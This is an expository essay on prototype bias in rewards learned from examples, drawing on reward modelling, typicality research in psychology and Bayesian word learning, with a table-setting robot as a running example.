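# Prototype bias when goals are specified by examples rather than rules

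## Goals given by examples, and how a valid result can be marked down

Developers specify a goal by examples when they show a learner instances of success, demonstrations or comparisons instead of stating a rule. They do this for goals that people can recognise more easily than define, such as a tidy room or a helpful answer, and much chatbot training and some robot training depend on it. From the examples, the machine learns a reward, which is a numerical score for outcomes, and then pursues outcomes that score well. Prototype bias is one way this can go wrong. A prototype is the central or average member of a category, and a learned reward has a prototype bias if it scores valid but atypical results below equally valid typical ones.

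### Rules and examples

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared giving a goal by rule with giving it by example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. Another takes off his own hat at the door and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The second boy is left with the question, "How much of the performance must be imitated?" He has to work out whether it matters that his father used his left hand, moved slowly, or put the hat under the seat. He relies on common sense and his knowledge of what adults think important.

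A machine that learns from examples faces the boy's problem. Suppose a household robot is told to "set the table for four", and 100 arrangements would be acceptable. The user shows it some photographs, and 20 of the 100 look like them, with a rectangular table, two settings on each long side, forks on the left and knives on the right. The other 80 include round tables, bowls with chopsticks, cutlery in a jar for people to help themselves, and four settings in a row facing the window. A rule that each of four people needs a seat, something to eat from, something to eat with and a glass could cover all 100. The photographs cover them only if the robot works out that the shape of the table and the place of the fork don't matter.

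Rules also have gaps. Hart observes that a ban on vehicles in the park plainly excludes a car but does not settle whether an electric toy car is allowed. Whoever applies the ban has to decide whether the toy is enough like a car in the respects that matter. The boy in the church had to make much the same judgment. Rules and examples therefore differ in degree, although the wording of a rule does specify the relevant features more firmly than an example can.

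Developers often combine rules with examples. OpenAI publishes a document of rules for its models called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), short examples accompany the rules, usually with one compliant and one non-compliant response, and often on a hard prompt near a decision boundary. A user who photographs an ordinary dinner table as an example is instead choosing a typical case, far from the boundary.

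Examples come in three main forms. An instance of success shows only the finished result, such as a photograph of a laid table. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) points out that users can supply these even for tasks they cannot perform, for instance by searching the internet. A set of them can show several ways the finished job might look. A demonstration shows the whole task being done, from taking the dishes out of the cupboard to placing the last glass. In a comparison, the user picks the better of two laid tables.

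*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations and comparisons as choices from different sets of options. The options are the two tables on display in a comparison, and all the tables the person could have laid in a demonstration. A learner that assumes the person chose well therefore infers from a demonstration that this table scores at least as high as every other possible table. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one example, and it depends on a set of options that nobody observes and the learner may get wrong. If the user does not own a round table, a learner that assumes one was available will take its absence as some evidence against round tables.

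### How a reward model turns choices into scores

A reward model is a model that has learned from human or machine judgements to give outputs a score. The standard way to fit one to pairs, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out for language models, is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

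P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the reward model gives a table like the photographs a score of 2 and a round table a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people would pick the first table with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 times out of 100. Training starts from the choices people actually made and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. If raters picked the first table 60 times out of 100, the best-fitting difference is log(60/40), about 0.41. If they split evenly, it is zero. Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so the scale has no natural dividing point between failure and success.

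The formula has no term for validity. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one in the pair, and both may be correct or both wrong. Some rating forms don't allow ties, and developers commonly reduce even graded preferences to a winner and a loser. A rater who sees two good tables and can't mark a tie has to pick one, and the data then reflects whatever decided the choice. Random choices average out over many raters, but if raters pick the more familiar table, the reward model also learns to favor familiarity.

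An output's rarity need not lower its score. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when the winner and loser for a given prompt are drawn independently, the right Bradley-Terry score is the logarithm of the output's frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers. A round table that makes up 2% of the winners and 2% of the losers scores log 1, or zero, and so does a rectangular one that makes up 60% of each. The round table scores below the rectangular one only if it loses more often than it wins. This result assumes an ideal fit and covers only the kinds of comparison found in the data. If an arrangement was never compared with anything, the model extrapolates its score from the rest of the data.

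Developers use the scores in two ways. They can generate several outputs and keep the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-N, or they can train the system that produces the outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides this training into three steps: people judge outputs, developers fit a reward model to the judgements, and developers adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher, often with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

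Only the order of the scores matters for picking a winner. Sun (2024) makes a related point in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, arguing that developers could do without the Bradley-Terry model because later optimisation needs a correct ranking from the reward model. A very small prototype bias can therefore have a large effect. If the robot draws up eight candidate tables, each with a 20% chance of resembling the photographs, and the reward model scores every such table slightly above all the others, one of them wins unless none of the eight resembles the photographs. The probability of that is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 0.17. So about 83% of the tables the robot lays resemble the photographs, compared with 20% of the candidates. All of these tables are valid, but the user rarely sees the other 80 arrangements.

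### Valid, typical, and the two kinds of error

A valid output satisfies the instruction as the person meant it, however common or rare that output is. Typicality is how good or usual an example of its kind something is. Most people, for instance, consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Researchers measure typicality by people's ratings, by frequency, or by likelihood under a language model, and these measures can give different results. For example, many people might rate a formal setting with three glasses per person as an excellent example of a laid table, though few households lay one.

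A criterion that passes or fails outputs can make two kinds of error. A false rejection scores a valid output as a failure, as when the robot clears away the chopsticks and starts again. A false acceptance scores an invalid output as a success, such as a table with candles, a tablecloth and two settings on each side but no chairs. If the robot accepted only the 20 arrangements that look like the photographs, it would falsely reject 80 of the 100 valid ones. Accepting any table with four plates on it would lead to very few false rejections, but the robot would then also accept a table with no cutlery. Because loosening a criterion to reduce false rejections tends to increase false acceptances, a low rate of false rejection is hard to interpret without knowing the rate of false acceptance.

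Prototype bias includes false rejection, but it can also lower the scores of valid results that are accepted. A reward model produces a score, and someone has to choose a cut-off before it rejects anything. All 100 tables might clear the cut-off while the 80 unusual ones still scored slightly lower, and in the best-of-eight case above, that difference was enough to affect which result was selected.

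Examples carry information, and a user who supplies six pictures of formal table settings may well mean "formal". In that case the jar of cutlery is not valid and its low score is correct. We can therefore tell whether a learned reward scores valid but atypical outputs too low only when something other than the examples settles what is valid, such as the user's own later verdict, a rule the experimenter wrote down beforehand, or a test that an answer passes or fails. Even then, a user may find two tables equally acceptable but like one better, in which case a gap in the scores reflects that preference and is misleading as a measure of success.

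### Three possible causes

Suppose the robot's reward does score the round table too low. The error could come from the people who supplied the examples, the learner, or the raters, and the low score would look the same in each case.

People who specify a goal by examples may give typical ones. Machine learning studies a formal version of this problem using positive and unlabelled data, where a learner sees some valid cases marked as valid and many other cases with no mark. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) calls the chance that a given valid case is marked its propensity score. Most methods assume this chance is the same for all valid cases, which would make the marked ones a random sample of them. But people may mark the cases that are easier to obtain or "more obviously positive" (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018, *Beyond the Selected Completely At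 Random Assumption*).

Suppose a slightly more adventurous user photographs each of the 20 ordinary tables with probability 0.4 and each of the 80 unusual ones with probability 0.025. On average, this gives eight photographs of ordinary tables and two of unusual ones. Ordinary tables then make up 80% of the examples, although they are only 20% of the valid arrangements. A learner that scores each table by the chance that this user would photograph it gives an ordinary table 0.4 and an unusual one 0.025. The learner has estimated those chances correctly, so the bias comes from the user's choice of which tables to photograph.

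If the propensities are known, the learner can correct the bias by weighting each photograph by one over its propensity. The eight ordinary photographs then count as 2.5 each and the two unusual ones as 40 each, which restores the true proportions of 20 to 80. *PUe* (2026) bases a learning method on such weights. But weighting cannot help in the running example, because the user took no photographs of unusual tables.

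To show that people choose typical examples, a researcher needs to know all the valid options, observe which ones people pick to show a learner, and find that the picks are more typical, on average, than the full set. The researcher also has to rule out availability, since a user whose only table is rectangular will photograph a rectangular table whatever they think of round ones.

The learner may generalise too narrowly, even from a fair set of examples. One cause is its assumption about how the examples were sampled. Eysenbach and colleagues show that success examples alone cannot determine how likely a state is to count as success, because that also depends on how often the user was in that state. They imagine a person who usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level, and a robot that mostly handles shelves near the ground. If the robot assumes that the person's habits match its own,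 it concludes that the higher shelf is more satisfactory.

The same mistake is easy to make with tables. Suppose the user has laid 100 tables, 80 ordinary and 20 unusual, and all of them were fine. A learner that knows this divides each kind's share of the successes by its share of the attempts. The result is 1 for both kinds (80%/80% and 20%/20%), so it finds them equally successful. But if the learner assumes the user tried both kinds equally often, it will conclude that ordinary tables are four times as successful.

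To show that the learner, rather than its examples, causes the bias, an experiment has to control for the examples. One design gives the learner a random sample of the valid tables, with unusual ones included in proportion, and checks whether it still marks down unusual tables that were not in the sample. Another gives the same examples to two learners that make different assumptions about how the examples were sampled, so any difference in their scores must come from the learners.

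Raters may prefer familiar outputs. To test this, a study can give them pairs of outputs that are equally valid but differ in typicality, measured independently of the raters' choices. If raters pick the more typical output clearly more than half the time, they favor typicality, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts that preference into a difference in reward. It would still be unclear whether they mistook the unusual output for a wrong one or merely liked it less, so a careful study asks about correctness and preference separately. If raters split evenly but the reward model still scores the two outputs differently, the raters' preferences don't explain the difference.

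The finished system's behaviour is poor evidence for any of these causes, so one has to look for prototype bias in the scores. Casper and colleagues treat problems with the human feedback, the reward model and the final training separately, and final training could narrow a system's behaviour by itself. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a trained model gives nearly the same answer each time although many good answers exist. A robot whose reward model scored all 100 tables exactly alike might still lay the same one every evening, because repeating itself would not lower its reward.

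## Odd numbers and birds: why some members of a category seem better than others

A robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does, but both are birds. Psychologists and philosophers long assumed that a definition settles what belongs to a category, which would make all its members equally good examples. Experiments in the 1970s showed that people readily rank members of everyday categories by how good an example each one is, and some researchers concluded that membership itself comes in degrees. If that were true of the household robot's task, a rectangular table with two settings on each long side would satisfy "set the table for four" more fully than a round one would. A reward that scored the round table lower would then be accurate, and the lower score would not be evidence of prototype bias.

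### What typicality ratings measure

Rosch (1975) collected the best-known ratings in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*. She gave 209 students in the United States lists of 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, such as fruit, birds and furniture. The students rated each item from 1, a very good example of the category, to 7, a very poor one. In the instructions, she described a retriever as "a very doggy dog" and a Pekinese as a less doggy one. She added that this had nothing to do with liking, since a person may prefer to own a Pekinese.

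The students agreed closely. When Rosch split them at random into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the top item a 1. *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, by the philosophers Laurence and Margolis (1999), reproduces fruit ratings from an earlier, smaller study by Rosch: 1.3 for apple, 2.3 for plum, pineapple and strawberry, 4.7 for fig and 6.2 for olive.

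On the 1975 scale, a 7 could mean either that an item fitted the category very poorly or that it was "not a member at all". A student who rated something 7 as an example of furniture may or may not have thought it was furniture.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for what the good examples of a category have in common. They took 20 items from each of six categories and had 400 students write down the attributes of six items each, with a minute and a half per item. They weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then scored each item by adding up the weights of its attributes. If 15 of the 20 fruits were sweet and 4 had a stone, a fruit with just those two attributes would score 19. The items with high scores, which shared many attributes with other members of their category, were the ones that earlier raters had called typical.

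In four of the six categories, all 20 items shared only one of the attributes that students listed, and in the other two they shared none. For fruit, the shared attribute was "you eat it", which is also true of other foods, such as bread. A learner could not have found a rule for these categories in the students' lists.

Typical members also come to mind early and often when people list a category. When people list furniture, for example, they name chairs much more often than bookshelves, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Listing what comes to mind is a different task from choosing examples for a learner, so this does not show that people would also choose chairs to teach the category. Laurence and Margolis report that typicality ratings mostly do not correlate with how frequent or familiar the items are.

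### A category with a rule that everyone knows

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated Rosch's experiments using four categories that have a definition (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure) alongside sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable. A whole number is odd if dividing it by two leaves a remainder of one, so 3 and 2,817 are equally odd.

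In their first experiment, people rated members of all eight categories, and they rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, just as they did with fruit. The second experiment measured how long people took to confirm that an item belonged to its category. They were faster with typical members, again in both kinds of category. Laurence and Margolis note that people rated 8 as a better example of an even number than 34, and were quicker to answer correctly that 8 is even.

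The third experiment matters most because the same people made both judgements. Armstrong and colleagues asked a new group whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. The group said it is not for categories like odd number, and Laurence and Margolis report that the answer was unanimous for even numbers. The same people then rated the examples and again gave some numbers better ratings than others. They can't have meant that 34 is less even than 8, since they had just said that no number is more even than another.

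Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a method that gives the same result for fruit and for odd numbers reveals little about how either concept is structured. The narrower lesson for goals is that a more typical result is not necessarily a more valid one. A user who calls the rectangular table a better example of a laid table may consider the round one just as good a result.

Numbers make the resulting error easy to see. Suppose the instruction is "name an even number" and raters choose between two answers, 8 and 34. If 70% of them pick 8 because it seems the better example, the Bradley-Terry formula gives 8 a score log(70/30), or about 0.85, higher than 34's. This difference would clearly be prototype bias, since both numbers are even. The example is hypothetical. Armstrong and colleagues asked people how good the numbers were as examples, and people might answer differently if asked which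 number better followed an instruction.

Laurence and Margolis offer an explanation of why people rate 8 and 34 differently but treat them as equally even. They suggest that typicality reflects the usual signs of belonging to a category, and that people can use a sign as evidence without thinking that it makes the thing what it is. Flying and singing are signs of a bird, but people know that a plucked bird that does neither is still a bird. Armstrong and colleagues give the more elaborate example of a tame, toothless, albino tiger with three legs, which is still a tiger, whereas a convincing toy tiger is not. A learner that relied only on the usual signs would wrongly reject the albino and accept the toy.

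A simple scoring scheme from Laurence and Margolis shows how this happens. It uses six features of birds: they fly, sing, lay eggs, are small, nest in trees and eat insects. An animal gains a point for each feature it has and loses one for each it lacks. A robin has all six and scores 6. A chicken has only one in their table, laying eggs, so it scores 1 minus 5, or −4. The scores reflect fairly well how typical the two birds are, but a cut-off at zero would wrongly reject the chicken as a bird.

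Some psychologists divide a concept into a quick procedure that relies on signs of membership and a core, such as a definition, that people consult when they have time. Laurence and Margolis object that this helps only if there is a definition to put in the core, and nobody has found one for most everyday concepts. The objection also applies to machines. A developer can check whether a number is even by dividing it by two, but has no comparable test for whether an answer is helpful, so a reward model for helpfulness may have only signs to learn from.

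People sometimes confuse typicality with validity, even when a category has a definition. The encyclopedia describes a 2013 study by the psychologist Gary Lupyan in which people rated a triangle with three unequal sides as less typical than one with equal sides. They were also more likely to say that the unequal one was not truly a triangle, or that its angles did not add up to 180 degrees. Rushing may make this worse. In the experiments of Armstrong and colleagues, people took longer to judge less typical members and made more mistakes about them. A rater in a hurry could therefore mark an unusual output as wrong when they would have accepted it with more time.

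Unlike odd numbers, everyday categories also have borderline cases. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about bookends, and they changed many of their own answers on such items between sessions. The forum post *Concepts Don’t Work That Way* quotes the rate of change as 22% for intermediate items and less than 3% for the best examples and the clear nonmembers.

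Hampton reanalysed these data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the more typical an item was, the more likely people were to accept it as a member. The relation was strong but had systematic exceptions, some of which arose because unfamiliarity affected the typicality ratings. In everyday categories, then, low typicality is evidence that something may not belong, and a learner with no rule should not ignore it. A stack of plates on a sideboard next to an empty table is an atypical answer to "set the table for four", and many users would say it is not an answer at all. The round table is atypical too, but hardly anyone would call it a borderline case. A test for prototype bias needs outputs like the round table, whose validity people agree on when asked directly.

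### Learning from an average or from stored examples

Psychologists have two main models of how a learner gets from examples to a judgement about something new. A prototype learner averages the examples and compares the new item with the average. An exemplar learner stores every example, measures the new item's similarity to each one and adds up the results. If the examples are x1 to xn, the new item is y, and d is the distance between two items, the scores are:

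Prototype: score(y) = exp(−c · d(y, m)), where m = (x1 + … + xn) / n

Exemplar: score(y) = exp(−c · d(y, x1)) + … + exp(−c · d(y, xn))

The constant c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed an early exemplar model in 1978, in which each differing feature multiplies the similarity by a number between 0 and 1. Robert Nosofsky later generalised the model to distances, giving more weight to the dimensions that a learner attends to more. To choose between categories, the learner compares the item's total similarity to the stored members of each.

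An experiment with dots seems at first to favour the prototype learner. In *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas*, Posner and Keele (1968) drew a few prototype patterns, such as dots in the shape of a triangle, and made distorted copies by shifting every dot at random. People learned to sort the copies into categories without seeing the originals. According to the encyclopedia, they then classified the originals better than new distortions, and only slightly less accurately than the distortions they had studied. Many psychologists concluded that people had worked out and stored the average of each category.

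An exemplar learner can produce the same result without computing an average. For example, four studied patterns might lie one step north, east, south and west of a prototype the learner has never seen. With c set to 1, the prototype scores 4 · exp(−1), or 1.47. A new pattern one step north-east of the prototype is close to two of the studied patterns but far from the other two, and scores 1.25. The northern studied pattern matches itself perfectly and scores 1.62. Posner and Keele found the same order, with studied patterns first, the unseen prototype close behind and new distortions last.

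A pure prototype learner would score the centre highest and the northern and north-eastern patterns equally, because both are one step from the average. People instead tend to do best on items they have already seen, which suggests, according to the encyclopedia, that memories of particular examples strongly affect their judgements. The success of an average is therefore weak evidence that a learner has stored one.

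The two learners differ much more when one example is unusual. Suppose a user photographs four tables, three of them 5 feet long and one 10 feet long, and all four are equally valid. Only length varies, and c is again 1. The average length is 6.25 feet. A 5-foot table is 1.25 feet from the average, so the prototype learner gives it a score of exp(−1.25), or 0.287. A 10-foot table is 3.75 feet away and gets exp(−3.75), or 0.024, so the shorter table scores about 12 times as high. The exemplar learner gives the 5-foot table 3 + exp(−5), or 3.01, and the 10-foot table 1 + 3 · exp(−5), or 1.02, so the shorter table scores only about 3 times as high.

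Without the photograph of the long table, both learners would have favoured the 5-foot table by exp(5), or about 148 to 1. One atypical example greatly reduces the ratio for both learners, but about four times as much for the exemplar learner. That learner's remaining preference comes almost entirely from having seen three short tables and only one long one. If it gave the long table's photograph three times the weight, as a propensity correction might, the two lengths would score the same.

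Reweighting helps the prototype learner less. With the same weights, its average moves to 7.5 feet, halfway between the two lengths, and it also scores them equally, but it now scores a 7.5-foot table, which the user never showed, about 12 times higher than either. This is probably harmless for table length, but it would be a problem for cutlery, because the average of a setting with one fork and a setting with two chopsticks is half a fork and one chopstick.

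Storing examples is also limited, because each one mainly helps the items near it. A 15-foot table scores 0.007 with the exemplar learner, less than a hundredth of the 10-foot table's score. By the same reasoning, a photograph of a round table would do little to raise the score of the jar of cutlery. The size of these effects also depends on c. If similarity fell a tenth as fast, both learners would favour the 5-foot table over the 10-foot one by only about 1.3 to 1, and it would hardly matter which learner the robot used.

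People seem to generalise more from typical examples than from atypical ones. In research described in the encyclopedia, people who were told that robins have more potassium in their blood than humans readily concluded that all birds do. They were more reluctant to conclude this when told the same fact about penguins. A learner that generalised this way would treat a photograph of an ordinary table as evidence about laid tables in general, but a photograph of a round one as evidence mostly about round ones.

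Neither formula accounts for how the user chose the photographs. A learner that does, through what psychologists call the size principle, can treat three near-identical examples as a hint that the user wants something narrow. A reward model built on a neural network isn't designed to compute either formula, and we would need experiments to tell which of the two learners it resembles, if either.

### Categories that exist because of a goal

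Some categories, unlike birds, exist only because somebody has a goal. "Things to take out of a burning house" can include a child, a passport and a photo album, which have little else in common. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied such goal-derived categories in 1985. People rate their members as better or worse examples too, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the ratings follow whatever dimension serves the goal, such as how valuable and irreplaceable a thing is for the burning house, or how many calories a food has for dieting.

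The best example of a food to eat on a diet is the one closest to the ideal of having as few calories as possible, not the one closest to the average diet food. Prototype and exemplar learners both get this wrong if they receive only examples of success. Suppose a dieter shows a robot four acceptable dishes with 100, 150, 200 and 350 calories, which average 200. A prototype learner gives its top score to a 200-calorie dish. Both learners score the 350-calorie dish above a 20-calorie salad, although the dieter would choose the salad. The prototype learner does this because 350 is closer to the average than 20 is, and the exemplar learner does it because it has a stored example of the 350-calorie dish and nothing close to the salad.

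Most instructions to a machine are more like the diet category than the bird category. People want a table that is easy to eat at, or an answer that solves their problem, and an output can be better than every example they supplied. A learner that scores outputs by their resemblance to the examples will give such an output a lower score because it is unusual. The loss is greater than with the round table, because the user misses an improvement and not just some variety.

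Comparisons can help here. If a dieter picks a 100-calorie dish over a 150-calorie one, and 150 over 200, the robot can learn that fewer calories are better and apply this to dishes it has never seen. But if it considered only calories, it would eventually go too far and serve a glass of water, which has no calories but isn't dinner.

Barsalou's finding also complicates the search for prototype bias, because a "good example" of a category based on a goal can mean either a typical member or one that serves the goal well. If people rate the salad a better diet food than the 350-calorie dish, a reward that ranks the two the same way reflects what the dieter wants. Its lower score for the richer dish is not an error, even if the dish is within the dieter's limits. A researcher testing for prototype bias would therefore do better to measure typicality by how common an output is, or how closely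 it resembles the examples, than by ratings of how good an example it is.

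## Three Dalmatians: how a learner narrows a goal when the examples are alike

People often consider how someone chose the examples, which the prototype and exemplar formulas don't do, and they may infer a narrow goal when the examples are alike. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, studied this inference in people learning new words. The inference is sound if the learner is right about how the person chose the examples, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

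### One Dalmatian or three

A child who hears someone call a passing Dalmatian a "fep" can't tell whether the word means Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Xu and Tenenbaum gave 22 students this problem on a computer. A puppet called Mr. Frog spoke another language and needed help picking out the objects he wanted. The students saw one or three photographs labeled with a made-up word, then picked everything else with that name from a set of 24 objects. The set contained two more Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals, eight vegetables and eight vehicles. Other trials began with a green pepper or a yellow truck, and the percentages below are averages over all three kinds of trial.

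After seeing one Dalmatian, the students picked 96% of the other Dalmatians, 76% of the other dogs and 9% of the other animals. After seeing three Dalmatians, they still picked 95% of the Dalmatians but only 16% of the other dogs. Seeing three different dogs raised the share of other dogs they picked to 91%. After seeing a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig, they picked 87% of the other animals.

The two extra Dalmatians did not rule out any meanings, because every meaning that fits one Dalmatian also fits three. A learner that only eliminates wrong meanings would have had no reason to change its answer.

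Xu and Tenenbaum also found the same narrowing in two experiments with three- and four-year-olds. In the second, the experimenter named a single toy three times for one group and three similar toys once each for the other, so both groups heard the word equally often. The first group extended the word to 40% of the toys that matched only at the level of "dog" or "truck", and the second to 6%. The children apparently kept track of how many different objects had the name, not just how often they heard it.

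The made-up words had no correct meaning, so a student who refused to call a Labrador a fep made no mistake. These experiments show how people generalise from similar examples, but they can't show false rejection.

### Strong sampling, weak sampling and the size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum explain the narrowing by what people assume about how the examples were chosen. Under strong sampling, someone picks the examples at random from the concept, as when a speaker who knows what "fep" means points out a few feps. Under weak sampling, someone picks objects at random without regard to the concept and then learns whether the word applies to each.

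Suppose a concept has K members. Under strong sampling, each member has a 1/K chance of being the next example. If the picks are independent and the same object can come up twice, the probability of a particular series of n examples is:

P(examples | concept) = (1/K)^n

This holds if all the examples belong to the concept; otherwise the probability is zero. A smaller concept gives each of its members a higher probability, and its advantage over a larger concept multiplies with every example that fits both. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

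Under weak sampling, objects turn up independently of the concept, which determines only whether each one gets the name. Every concept that fits the names therefore predicts them equally well, so further examples of the same kind give the learner no reason to narrow the meaning.

The learner combines this likelihood with its prior, which is how plausible it found each meaning beforehand. Suppose there are ten times as many dogs as Dalmatians, and the learner initially thinks a new word is ten times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian". After one Dalmatian, the size principle favours the narrow meaning by 10 to 1, which cancels the prior and leaves even odds. After three, it favours the narrow meaning by 1,000 to 1, so the odds after including the prior are 100 to 1 for "Dalmatian".

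To decide whether a word applies to a new object, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the meanings that include the object. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015) work through an example using Xu and Tenenbaum's model in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*. The probability of calling a terrier a fep is 71% after the learner sees one Labrador called a fep, and 12% after three.

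The model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the adults' average choices. The correlation rose to 0.99 when Xu and Tenenbaum made everyday categories such as "dog" ten times as plausible in advance, though they chose that factor to fit the data. The model needs some prior of this kind. If every possible set of objects were equally plausible in advance, the size principle would favour the set containing only the examples, and a robot would accept only the tables in the photographs.

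The size principle favours small concepts, whether or not their members are typical. A Dalmatian is not an especially typical dog, but three Dalmatians were enough to make learners exclude the Labrador. By the same reasoning, ten photographs of round tables would lead a robot to reject rectangular tables. The principle produces a prototype bias only when the person supplies typical examples.

The same narrowing applies to any feature that the examples happen to share. Xu and Tenenbaum discuss an experiment by Prasada and colleagues in which people who saw an irregular lump of an unfamiliar material tended to call it "some blicket", as if "blicket" were a substance. When they saw several lumps with the same irregular shape, they preferred "a blicket", as if the word named a kind of object, since random pieces of a substance would be unlikely to match so well. A robot could find many such coincidences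 in a user's photographs. If the user owns one white tablecloth and it appears in all of them, the tablecloth will look to the robot like part of the instruction.

### Examples from someone who does not know the word

If sampling assumptions explain the narrowing, the same three examples should narrow a word's meaning less when the person who picked them did not know the word. Xu and Tenenbaum tested this in a separate study of 14 adults and 24 children, with simple computer-drawn objects. In one condition, the experimenter pointed to three very similar objects and called each a fep. In the other, she named only the first and asked the learner to find two more, promising the children a sticker if they got both right. To be safe, the learners chose similar objects, and she confirmed their choices.

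Both groups ended up with essentially the same three examples. Adults and children mostly kept the word to the narrow category when the experimenter had picked all three, while learners who had picked two of the three themselves extended it to the wider category. Since the examples hardly differed, the learners' assumptions about them must have caused the difference.

The study was small, and its effect now looks smaller than it first did. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), Lewis and Frank repeated it with adults five times, four times online and once in person. All five results were in the same direction as the original, but only the last two were statistically significant. The original difference between the adult groups was about 1.5 standard deviations, while pooling all seven experiments gives about 0.5, which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

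The largest replication had 500 participants and found a difference of 0.7. Lewis and Frank excluded 63 of them because they had clicked on objects outside the narrow category when asked to find more examples. Only the group that picked its own examples could lose people this way, so the two groups were no longer strictly comparable. Even so, the pooled evidence supports the claim that who picked the examples has a real effect.

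### Ten photographs of ordinary tables

Now suppose the user of the household robot supplies ten photographs, each showing one of the 20 ordinary arrangements. For simplicity, the robot considers only two readings of "set the table for four": only those 20 arrangements are valid, or all 100 are. Before seeing the photographs, it finds the two readings equally plausible.

If the robot assumes that the user picks uniformly from the valid arrangements, each photograph has a probability of 1/20 on the narrow reading and 1/100 on the broad one. Each photograph therefore favours the narrow reading by 5 to 1, and ten of them favour it by 5^10, or about 9.8 million to 1.

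But the user may mean all 100 arrangements and still pick an ordinary one 90% of the time. If so, each ordinary arrangement has a probability of 0.9/20, or 0.045, only slightly less than the 0.05 it has on the narrow reading. The right ratio in favor of the narrow reading is then 1/0.9 for each photograph and (1/0.9)^10, or about 2.9 to 1, for all ten.

The photographs could also have come from weak sampling, for example if the robot had laid ten ordinary tables of its own choosing and the user had approved them all. The user would approve them under either reading, so the odds stay even.

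| What the robot assumes | Odds for "only these 20" | Probability that an unusual table is valid |
|---|---|---|
| The user picks uniformly from the valid tables | 9.8 million to 1 | About 1 in 10 million |
| The user picks ordinary tables 90% of the time | 2.9 to 1 | 26% |
| The choice of tables did not depend on what is valid | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The robot's near-certainty in the first row is a mistake only if the user does not pick uniformly. A user who meant all 100 arrangements and picked uniformly would produce ten ordinary tables about once in ten million attempts, so the robot would almost never be misled. A user who favours ordinary tables 90% of the time would produce ten of them in about 35% of attempts. The error therefore requires both a user who gives typical examples and a robot that assumes the user picks uniformly.

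Sending more photographs of the same kind makes the error worse. Another ten photographs of ordinary tables would raise the odds in the first row to about 95 trillion to 1.

A little doubt about how the user picks examples greatly reduces the robot's overconfidence in the narrow reading. If the robot gives a 99% chance to uniform picking and a 1% chance to the 90% habit, its odds for the narrow reading fall from 9.8 million to 1 to about 290 to 1.

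If the robot trusts every photograph, a single one of a round table rules out the narrow reading, which gives such a photograph a probability of zero. But Xu and Tenenbaum note that a learner may discount an odd example as an outlier. Suppose the robot thinks one photograph in 1,000 is an accident, equally likely to show any of the 80 unusual tables, and it receives the ten photographs of ordinary tables and one of a round table. If it assumes the user picks tables uniformly, it still favours the narrow reading by about 12,000 to 1 and treats the round table as a mistake. If it assumes the user picks ordinary tables 90% of the time, it favours the broad reading by about 35 to 1.

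### What people assume about examples

People seem to assume that when someone shows them a set of things, that person chose the set for a reason. In *The Intentional Selection Assumption*, Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues (2021) argue that this applies even to everyday decisions, such as choosing between a printed and a digital newspaper subscription, where people may infer the goals of whoever offered the options. They report two experiments in which such social cues influenced what people chose.

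Colantonio and colleagues distinguish strong sampling from pedagogical sampling, in which a teacher picks the examples most likely to lead the learner to the right concept. The absence of a round table is even more informative under pedagogical sampling, because a helpful teacher who meant all 100 arrangements would probably have included one. Lewis and Frank describe an experiment in which children behaved as though they assumed pedagogical sampling. When a knowledgeable teacher demonstrated one function of a toy, the children discovered fewer of its other functions than when the demonstration looked accidental.

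The people who give examples have expectations too. Kareev and Avrahami (1990), in *Is There a Default Similarity Distance for Categories?*, asked 419 schoolchildren and university students which pictures they would use to teach an alien to recognise a category such as "animal", "dog" or "bulldog". People were more likely to show several different members for wide categories like "animal", and more likely to add non-members, such as another breed, for narrow ones like "bulldog". Some did neither, including 39% of the youngest children and 22% of the university students. Kareev and Avrahami suggest that these people relied on a default idea of how varied a category is and expected the learner to share it.

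A user who shows a robot one ordinary table may expect it to accept a reasonable range of other tables. But if people tend to vary their examples when they mean something broad, ten similar photographs are some evidence that the user means something narrow. The robot would miss this evidence if it ignored how people pick examples, and would give it far too much weight if it assumed they pick uniformly at random from everything that fits the goal.

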